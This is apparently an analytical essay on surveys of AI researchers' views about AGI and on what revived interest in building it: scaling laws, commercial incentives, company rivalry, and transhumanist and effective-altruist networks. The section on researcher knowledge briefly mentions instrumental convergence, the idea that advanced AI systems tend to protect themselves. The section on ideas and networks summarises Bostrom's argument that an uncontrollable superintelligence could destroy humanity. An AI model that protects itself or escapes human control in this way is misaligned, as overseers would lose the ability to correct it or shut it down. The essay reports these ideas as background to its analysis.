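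News reports often mix up four questions: whether researchers know the term "AGI", whether they think AGI is possible, whether they think current methods lead there, and whether they want the field to pursue it. A researcher can doubt that current methods lead to AGI and still want to build it. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. But he has spent years looking for another way to achieve it.

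### Who answers these surveys

Three surveys asked researchers about AGI directly. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed authors from across AI for University College London (UCL). AAAI (2025) surveyed its own community for a report on the future of AI research.

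| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | Share in academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | 327 published NLP researchers, about 5% of those eligible | 73% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 4.3% of those invited | 77%, including research organisations |
| AAAI | by March 2025 | 475 people, about 20% of them students | 67% |

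O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which is higher than the 4.3% in the table because it counts everyone who started the survey. They emailed 99,516 authors. Of these, 7,595 started, 5,318 finished, and 4,260 remained in the final analysis.

With 4,260 answers, the random error in a result near 50% is only about 1.5 percentage points. Non-response is a much bigger problem. Suppose 51% of those in the analysis believed something but only 35% of the other invited authors did. The true figure for all invited authors would be about 36%, and no one could detect the error from the survey's size.

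The direction of this bias is unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a large 2023 survey because she does not usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys probably attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. Mitchell later co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, so the survey missed at least one prominent critic of the aim.

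AAAI let respondents choose which survey topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots. The percentages on AGI may therefore describe far fewer than 475 people, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented them as the views of all 475.

### Do researchers know the term?

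In December 2024, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, informally tested whether people at the NeurIPS conference knew what "AGI" stood for. He stopped people in the conference hall, said he needed help settling a bet, and asked if they knew what it stood for. If they said yes, he asked them to spell it out. Of the 38 people he counted, 24 (63%) could do so. Most of the others said no, but a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

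A sample of 38 leaves a wide margin of error. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook one, gives the 95% interval as:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 24/38, n = 38 and z = 1.96, the interval is (0.682 ± 0.161) ÷ 1.101, or about 47% to 77%. It assumes that Gao stopped people at random, which is hard to do in a corridor.

Several online commenters found the poll's result implausible. One said they would have been surprised by anything below 95%, because OpenAI and DeepMind had talked openly about AGI for years and published many papers at NeurIPS. The commenters suggested three ways the poll might have gone wrong.

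One was language, since a Chinese researcher might know *tongyong rengong zhineng* but not the English abbreviation. Gao doubted that this explained much, because nearly all machine learning papers are in English and researchers from other countries usually learn the English terms. But he had not recorded where people came from, so he could not check.

Others suspected that people who disliked the term had pretended not to know it. Gao replied that he had asked what the letters stood for, not what AGI meant, and that the people who said no seemed confused rather than dismissive. He excluded two people who said yes but walked away without spelling it out. Including them would put the result between 60% and 65%, depending on whether they knew. A few others refused to answer. For the true figure to be 95%, Gao would have had to miss 242 people who knew the term, but he described refusals as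 rare.

The last objection was that NeurIPS had grown so much that many attendees were no longer typical AI researchers. This is the hardest to dismiss, because Gao did not ask people what work they did. He invited others to repeat the poll at NeurIPS or other conferences. Until someone does, the poll is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, though it is a good reason not to assume that everyone in the field knows the abbreviation.

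At least 80% of the NLP survey's respondents took a side on each question, including those about AGI. The rest said the question was ill-posed, they did not know enough, or they preferred not to answer. This does not necessarily contradict Gao, because Michael and colleagues wrote out "artificial general intelligence" in full, so people who had never seen the abbreviation could still respond. Their respondents were also active authors, with at least two recent papers each.

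Researchers know some related ideas even less well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of surveyed AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can have opinions on a subject without knowing its vocabulary, so not knowing the term "AGI" does not show a lack of interest in general AI.

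### Do they think AGI is possible?

O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether people agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of those who answered, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), describes "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research". That description is somewhat strong, given that almost half did not agree.

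"Inevitable" is also a much stronger word than "possible". A researcher who thinks AGI is achievable but expects governments to ban it should disagree with the statement. So should one who thinks it will probably arrive but is not certain. The 51% therefore probably underestimates how many respondents thought AGI was possible. It is weak evidence of how many wanted it, since people can think something is inevitable without wanting it, as with climate change.

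Neither the UCL nor the NLP survey defined AGI. Michael and colleagues deliberately left out a definition because any choice would have provoked objections, and told respondents to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt. This makes the answers harder to interpret. By the loosest definition in Google DeepMind's grid, AGI already existed in 2023.

Surveys that ask for dates usually define their terms. In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the one Mitchell had ignored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their median estimate gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The organisers defined this as machines outperforming people at every task. When they asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was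 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to this kind of survey altogether because, in their view, it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The objection is fair about the exact dates, but someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within 25 years considers it possible, whether or not the date is reliable.

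The most recent forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a survey held in April and May 2026. The panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so this is not strictly a survey of AI researchers. Under its demanding definition, a commercial system would have to outperform 90% of professionals at 90% or more of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

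These experts thought AGI likely this century but did not, on the whole, expect it soon. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, although medians of different answers do not combine exactly.

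### Do they think current methods lead there?

In 2022, 57% of the NLP researchers surveyed agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. The question covered language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Only 17% of the same group agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with any resources that might exist this century, could solve practically any important problem in NLP.

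The sceptics were also a much larger majority than respondents realised. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to guess what share of their peers would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 40% to 60%. The average guess for the statement on scaling was 47%, thirty points too high and the largest error in the survey. Guesses on the AGI questions were about right. Enthusiasts for scaling were probably more visible than their numbers justified, especially on Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. Anyone judging the field by online discussion in 2022 would also have overestimated support for scaling.

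Most of AAAI's respondents were sceptical too, with 76% saying that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Live Science described the question as being about large language models, but "current AI approaches" is broader. A researcher who expected robots to reach AGI by learning in simulated worlds, with existing methods and more computing power, would have disagreed with the majority even if they thought language models could not get there.

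Many researchers wanted a return to older methods. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. In the NLP survey, 50% thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important practical problems.

Later results have made much of this out of date. Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who led AAAI's study, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that AI could solve Olympiad mathematics problems but still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She considered this inconsistency a clear limitation of deep learning. In July 2025, four months after AAAI's report, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs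 in ordinary language, without a separate symbolic system, which weakens the case that reasoning at that level needs one.

Even forecasts from the spring of 2026 quickly became outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

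Whether this refutes the 76% depends on what counts as scaling. Much of the progress came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that UCL collected its answers before these models appeared. A sceptic could say that a new training method was needed, as sceptics had predicted, while a supporter of scaling could reply that reasoning models are still large neural networks that improve with more computing power. There is a similar dispute over symbolic methods, since a language model that runs a calculator or a proof checker uses explicit rules, though not in the way most advocates of symbolic methods had in mind.

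The sceptics may still be right that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. But the argument that current methods cannot reason well enough for difficult mathematics has failed, and anyone who based their doubts on it should have changed their mind. The 76% reflects opinion in early 2025 and should not be treated as what researchers think today. UCL's results need the same care, because the paper is dated March 2026 but the answers are from the summer of 2024.

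### Do they want the field to pursue it?

In the NLP survey, 58% agreed that understanding the potential development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Someone who wanted to prevent AGI could agree with that. Of those who agreed, 74% thought the field was making significant progress towards AGI, compared with 37% of the others. Some of them may have wanted to study AGI because they expected it, rather than because they hoped to build it.

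Almost three-quarters of respondents thought that AI-driven automation could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. About a third of that group, or 23% of all respondents, still did not think AGI should be a priority.

AAAI came closest to asking about the aim. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of its respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% chose AGI. The choice was lopsided because hardly anyone wants an unacceptable balance, and researchers who hoped to build AGI safely could choose only one part of that aim. The 23% is a reasonable estimate of how many respondents would put AGI first, but it probably understates how many would be glad to see the field achieve it.

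Their other answers fit this interpretation. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought AGI should be under public control if private companies developed it. Most respondents seem to have wanted AI research to continue without making AGI its main purpose, and to have been uneasy about leaving AGI to the companies most likely to build it.

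In UCL's survey, respondents who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among those who did not consider it inevitable, 10% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Belief that AGI will happen and enthusiasm for AI are clearly correlated, but the survey cannot show which leads to the other. Enthusiasts may find AGI easier to believe in, or people who believe in it may see more to gain from developing AI quickly.

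These are value judgements, and no new model can prove them right or wrong. A gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad is evidence about what AI can do, but not about who should control it or whether universities should fund it. New results may still change people's minds. A researcher who ignored AGI in 2025 because it seemed a century away has a reason to reconsider if it now seems ten years away, and might become keener to build it or to prevent it.

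### Universities and companies

Company leaders have been much more confident than the average survey respondent. The month AAAI published its survey results, Fortune contrasted them with statements by Sam Altman, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, who had said that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Both were raising money for companies whose value depended on such predictions. Their staff and other AI researchers in industry may not share their views.

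The surveys show some differences between academic and company researchers, but mostly on other subjects. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, as did 58% of people in industry. In UCL's survey, people in firms were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, by 7% to 4%, which would be surprising if companies were full of believers in AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues do not break down answers about AGI's inevitability by employer.

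"Industry" is also too broad a category. It includes both an engineer training OpenAI's next model and one forecasting demand for a supermarket. Rossi works for IBM, and LeCun was at Meta when he dismissed the scaling of language models, so two of the best-known sceptics were company researchers. About 90 of the AAAI survey's respondents and 72 of the NLP survey's worked in industry, probably only a few of them at frontier labs. All three surveys found people through their publications or a scientific society, which misses anyone whose employer keeps their work secret.

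Researchers' choices of employer are another possible indicator of what they want to build. AAAI reports that more and more of them work in companies, where computing hardware is easier to get. A study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that about 21% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. This increase came before ChatGPT. Companies offered far better pay and equipment, which would attract researchers whether they wanted to build AGI or improve advertising.

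Moves between companies are more informative, because pay and equipment differ less. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start a company with superintelligence as its only product, he gave up a senior post at a much larger organisation. A researcher could follow several hundred people who had offers from both a frontier lab and an employer that paid at least as well, such as a trading firm, and count how many chose the lab. Some would have chosen it for the interesting problems or the colleagues, so the researcher would also need to interview them.

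Researchers moving between universities and companies can also distort the surveys. Suppose 50 of 100 published researchers want to build AGI. If 20 of the 50 then join a frontier lab and stop publishing, a survey of published authors can reach only the other 80, of whom 30 want to build it. Measured support falls from 50% to 37.5%, although nobody has changed their mind and 20 more people are working on AGI full time.

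## What caused interest to return?

Interest in general AI returned well over a decade before ChatGPT, so the success of language models cannot be the original cause. A small network of people who already believed in general AI did much to revive it as a goal and raised some of the first money for that revival. Technical progress later gave many others a reason to agree with them. Commercial prospects and rivalry explain much of the growth in interest since 2022, but very little of the revival before 2015.

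A cause has to come before its effect, so dates are a simple test of each explanation. Four dates are especially useful: the first meetings of the AGI community in the mid-2000s, the founding of DeepMind in 2010, the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and the surge of interest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Technical progress

The simplest explanation is that people became interested in general AI because it started to work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who want the field to stop treating AGI as its main goal, agree that advances in large language models sparked the recent interest. If this were the whole explanation, interest should have risen a little after 2012, when deep learning had its first famous success, and much more after 2020.

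In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, an annual computer vision competition to name the objects in photographs. The network's five best guesses all missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Over the next few years, researchers used similar networks for speech, translation and Atari games. Each system was still narrow, but fields that had needed quite different methods could now use the same one.

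After five years, deep learning had revived interest in AI but had not brought general AI into the mainstream. In *Toward the Starting Line*, Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) described a boom in AI research but wrote that only "a small set of idealists" sustained the dream of AGI. They welcomed the previous decade's faster computers, larger datasets and better mathematics, but argued that gradual progress could not lead to AGI because nobody had found a place to start. They thought the field had succeeded by scaling down its ambitions.

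Language models made transfer between tasks practical, since a model that became better at predicting text could also become better at many other tasks. Developers then needed to know how much more spending would improve a model.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each one. Loss is a penalty for poor prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text, so a perfect predictor would score zero. When a model had enough data and its size suited the computing budget, the loss followed a power law:

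L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

Here C is the computing power used in training, α is about 0.050, and C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸. The unit is the petaflop-day, which is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. The formula gives these results:

| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
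| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. To halve the loss, a developer would need about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

These returns are poor but predictable. A company could train a few small models, extend the line through their results, and estimate how well a model a thousand times as expensive would predict text before paying for it. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them weakening at the upper end. The shape of the network hardly affected the results. Predictions on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, improved roughly in line with predictions on the kind used in training. Spending more was therefore a fairly safe way to get a model that was better at many things, which had never been true of expert systems.

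The trend cannot continue for ever, because part of any text is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a floor, L∞, that the loss can approach but not cross:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Suppose the loss is 2.0, the floor is 1.5 and α is still 0.05. Ten times the compute shrinks only the 0.5 above the floor, so the loss falls to 1.95. Without a floor it would fall to 1.78.

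The slope can also differ from one setting to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local descriptions of what researchers have observed, not as universal theorems. DeepMind researchers corrected one of these laws in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. DeepMind found that the two should grow together, and its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat a model four times as large that was trained with the same compute. Loss is also different from ability, and neither formula predicts when a model will be able to prove a theorem or run a business.

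Scaling laws alone do not explain the revival of interest in general AI, because researchers knew of similar patterns much earlier. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cites work from 1993 and 2017, but neither study started a race for AGI. By 2020, computing was far cheaper, and Kaplan and colleagues had found the pattern in models that could do many tasks. Companies have since spent billions of dollars based on this pattern, although researchers still disagree about its cause. One popular suggestion is that the pattern comes from language, in which word frequencies also follow a power law.

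### The bitter lesson

A year before the OpenAI study, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader argument for relying on computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

The argument depends on how long researchers are willing to wait. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, a fixed budget buys less than three times as much computing as at the start, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. After twenty years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much. By then, a simpler method that can use all of that computing has overtaken the program built on expert knowledge, which is often too complicated to benefit from it.

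Sutton gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some teams built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to teams whose statistical methods used far more computation. Sutton called the lesson bitter because experts usually disliked the winning approach. After Deep Blue won, many computer chess researchers complained that brute-force search was not how people played.

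The lesson concerns general methods, which can still produce narrow systems. Deep Blue is one of Sutton's main examples, yet it could play only chess. Sutton gives a reason to expect that methods using large amounts of computation will do best, but not that a single system will learn many tasks. Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity was no less important but had moved into designing the networks and preparing their training data. Sutton had already conceded a little of this in his essay, noting that modern vision networks still have some built-in assumptions about images.

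According to LessWrong's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, the company underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Its leaders had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. Faith in scaling therefore cannot be why Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010.

### Results in software and mathematics

By 2026, the case for technical progress could be made from what models could do, without relying on loss curves. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeeded half the time on some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the equivalent figure was about an hour, on an easier set of tasks. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed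 open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than in the previous 33 years combined.

These results came too late to start the revival, or even to explain why Meta, Amazon and Alibaba joined it. They have mainly changed what people expect. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade or more away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the progress in mathematics as a major reason.

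They have also changed what companies are willing to say about AGI. Musser reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company announced that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. But Ben Goertzel, who has long wanted AGI, told Musser that Astra helped him get more done but did nothing he could not have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

### Commercial prospects

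A company that sells a general-purpose model can spread the cost of training it across many markets. The promise of AGI adds a much larger prize, the wages that employers now pay. In April 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, announced that it wanted to automate all work and put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. For an investor who gave a company a one-in-a-thousand chance of capturing 1% of that, the expected return would be $600 million a year. On these numbers, investing can make sense even to someone who thinks the company will almost certainly fail.

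The size of the potential reward cannot explain the timing, however, because employers were already paying tens of trillions of dollars in wages in 2005, when hardly any investor was interested in general AI. Investors became interested as technical progress raised their estimate of the chance of success. If the commercial explanation is right, interest should therefore have stayed low until there was something to sell, then grown rapidly.

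The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, gives business a bigger role. In its account, interest in AGI revived in the 2010s when companies such as OpenAI adopted the term and made the promise that AGI was near central to their case for investment. It adds that scaling suited the few companies that already controlled the data, the computers and the routes to customers, which helps explain why they spent so much on scaling. But the account starts too late, since the AGI community had already been holding conferences for seven years when OpenAI began.

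The early companies had little to sell. Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010 partly because almost nobody else would have, according to LessWrong's review. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Thiel presumably wanted a profit, but he was backing a neglected idea rather than responding to market demand.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its aim of building AGI seems to have led to its business model, not the reverse. In July 2017 Sutskever, its research director, wrote in an email that its spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, although he believed that less than $10 billion would be enough for AGI. Donors were unlikely to give that much, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors. In 2025 alone it spent nearly twice Sutskever's figure on research and development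 of all kinds. OpenAI published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk and chose which messages to release, so the selection may be biased in its favor. Still, Sutskever wrote it five years before ChatGPT, and it shows that OpenAI needed money for AGI before it had a popular product.

### Rivalry

If the first organisation to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, an organisation that would prefer to wait still has a reason to hurry. An organisation may also want to build AGI only because it distrusts whoever would otherwise build it first. If this explanation is right, interest should spread from one organisation to the next, because each new entrant gives others a reason to follow. It cannot explain why the first entrant began, since that organisation had nobody to race.

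There is good evidence that rivalry helped create OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before, after Musk had tried to buy it himself. In February 2016, Musk warned his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year.

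Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in a single project. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, and both then supported OpenAI, a competitor. According to LessWrong's review, Hassabis felt that they had betrayed him.

Rivalry also influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release. According to Mallaby's history, OpenAI released it in a hurry because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Before then, the leading companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn.

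Competition between the United States and China became important later. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes companies in both countries spending hundreds of billions of dollars to outdo each other since ChatGPT's release. The AI Now Institute argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive powers and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead. This competition can help explain why governments support AGI companies, but the companies had decided to pursue AGI well before the US government took much interest.

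Some people doubt that China is a cause at all. Mallaby's book says that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition between American companies, though it may be reporting Hassabis's opinion. LessWrong's review disagrees, because most of the book's own evidence shows Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons unrelated to China. The review suggests that China is mainly a justification for a competition that people want anyway, and notes that countries more hostile to each other have agreed on nuclear treaties. This argument is persuasive about how the race began but less so about the period since 2024, because a company can fear Chinese competition and also use it as an excuse.

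National rivalry makes people spend more on whatever they already think will work, so it does not necessarily favour general AI either. In the 1980s, fear of Japan helped the Reagan administration win about $1 billion for its Strategic Computing Initiative, when enthusiasm for expert systems was at its height. The AI Now Institute compares the initiative with today's race.

### Ideas and networks

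Some of the people who revived interest in general AI had wanted or feared it long before it looked practical. Many of them belonged to overlapping movements concerned with the distant future. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits, and many expected machines to become superhuman too. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and some concluded that the best way was to prevent an AI catastrophe. If these movements caused the revival, interest should have appeared first among their members, regardless of technical success.

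DeepMind's first funding fits that prediction. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI to transform the world. Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky already feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he later became the best-known advocate of halting its development.

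Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the same fear to a much larger audience. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and that such a machine could destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any goal. Musk recommended the book that August, warning that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it early in 2015. By the end of that year both had helped found OpenAI, a laboratory to build AGI.

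Some people responded to warnings about AGI by trying to build it. They reasoned that AGI is possible and may come fairly soon, that whoever builds it will have enormous influence over what happens next, that nobody can stop it, and that careful people should therefore build it before careless ones do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued for the first two claims, and Altman's email to Musk adds the last two. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can stop AGI, since a reader who accepted the danger but thought governments could prevent it would have reached the opposite conclusion.

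In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the introduction to Thiel is a real example. The AI Now Institute makes a similar charge against everyone who warns of extinction. It argues that by presenting AI as immensely powerful, they have helped speed up the industry and drawn attention to the systems they wanted to restrain. The warnings also produced safety research and proposals to regulate or ban the most advanced systems, so their overall effect on the pace of development is uncertain, though their effect on the founding of OpenAI is much clearer.

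Philanthropists paid for some of this work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had invested in DeepMind and worried about human extinction, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year, before his conviction for fraud. These sums mattered when the laboratories were small, but philanthropy cannot explain the present scale of funding. Anthropic's May 2026 round was 130 times as large as Bankman-Fried's investment.

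Some researchers were motivated by curiosity rather than a philosophy. Bostrom once asked Geoffrey Hinton why he continued his research if he thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Such curiosity is as old as AI, so it helps explain why the aim of human-level AI survived, but not why it became popular when it did.

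### Gebru and Torres's account

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres give these movements the central role in the revival. They call the group TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an organised form of transhumanism in the 1990s, and singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Cosmists want to spread into space and remake the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, are a community around Yudkowsky that studies how to think and decide better. Longtermists think that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important questions in ethics.

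Gebru and Torres (2024) based their argument on the writings of leading figures, reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some of them developed transhumanism, which proposed to go beyond humanity altogether, and later transhumanists hoped to do this with genetic engineering and AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movements share this ancestry, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, and a preoccupation with intelligence that often goes with discriminatory attitudes. They say billionaires who sympathised with the movements then gave them enough money to make AGI a dominant goal.

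*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, adds that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the companies avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres prefer "well-scoped" systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine meant to do everything.

Their timing is plausible. Torres's *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. Gebru, who saw the change from inside the field, described it at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She recalled that people with these concerns were once on the fringe and could be avoided, and that many AI researchers laughed when Musk compared AI to the devil. Later, people with these concerns led much of the funding, and she felt they were preventing her from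 doing her job.

There are also personal links. At the same event, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, knew Goertzel well, and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Gebru and Torres invented the acronym because so many people had histories like this, and they wanted to avoid listing each person's affiliations.

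Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label identifies assumptions that outsiders might miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares this to American politics, in which Republicans and Democrats disagree about nearly everything except democracy. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts them all, since an effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist.

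Brennan also argues that much of the dispute is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten humanity within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. If this is right, ideology mattered most while the evidence was weak, and as AI improved, people could reach the same conclusions without having heard of Cosmism.

The link to eugenics is the weakest part of the causal argument. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, but this does not explain why hospitals use statistics today. An idea's origins can be a good reason to look for inherited prejudices, and Gebru and Torres quote leading figures who express some. But those origins are poor evidence of what motivates an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2023.

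The goal of general AI also has older and more ordinary origins. McCarthy and Minsky set it in 1955, and Nilsson and Laird returned to it without relying on transhumanism. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", although Hassabis shared its belief that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, but say that the ideologies still drive the race. This claim is most convincing where someone can trace a particular introduction, donation or decision, as with DeepMind's meeting with Thiel.

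### Fading stigma

For a long time, researchers had good reasons not to say they wanted to build general AI. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who even talked about building real thinking machines risked being thought "a nutcase". Altman recalls that in 2014, people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling the subject "cancelable". Both men have an interest in making their early work sound brave, but Alpcan and colleagues, who had no such interest, also described AGI's few conferences and journals in 2017 as niche.

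Thiel's view that DeepMind was too mainstream by 2012 seems to contradict this. Most likely, he and Altman were thinking of different groups. An investor in Silicon Valley could see others becoming interested in DeepMind, while a university researcher would still have lost standing by announcing a plan to build AGI.

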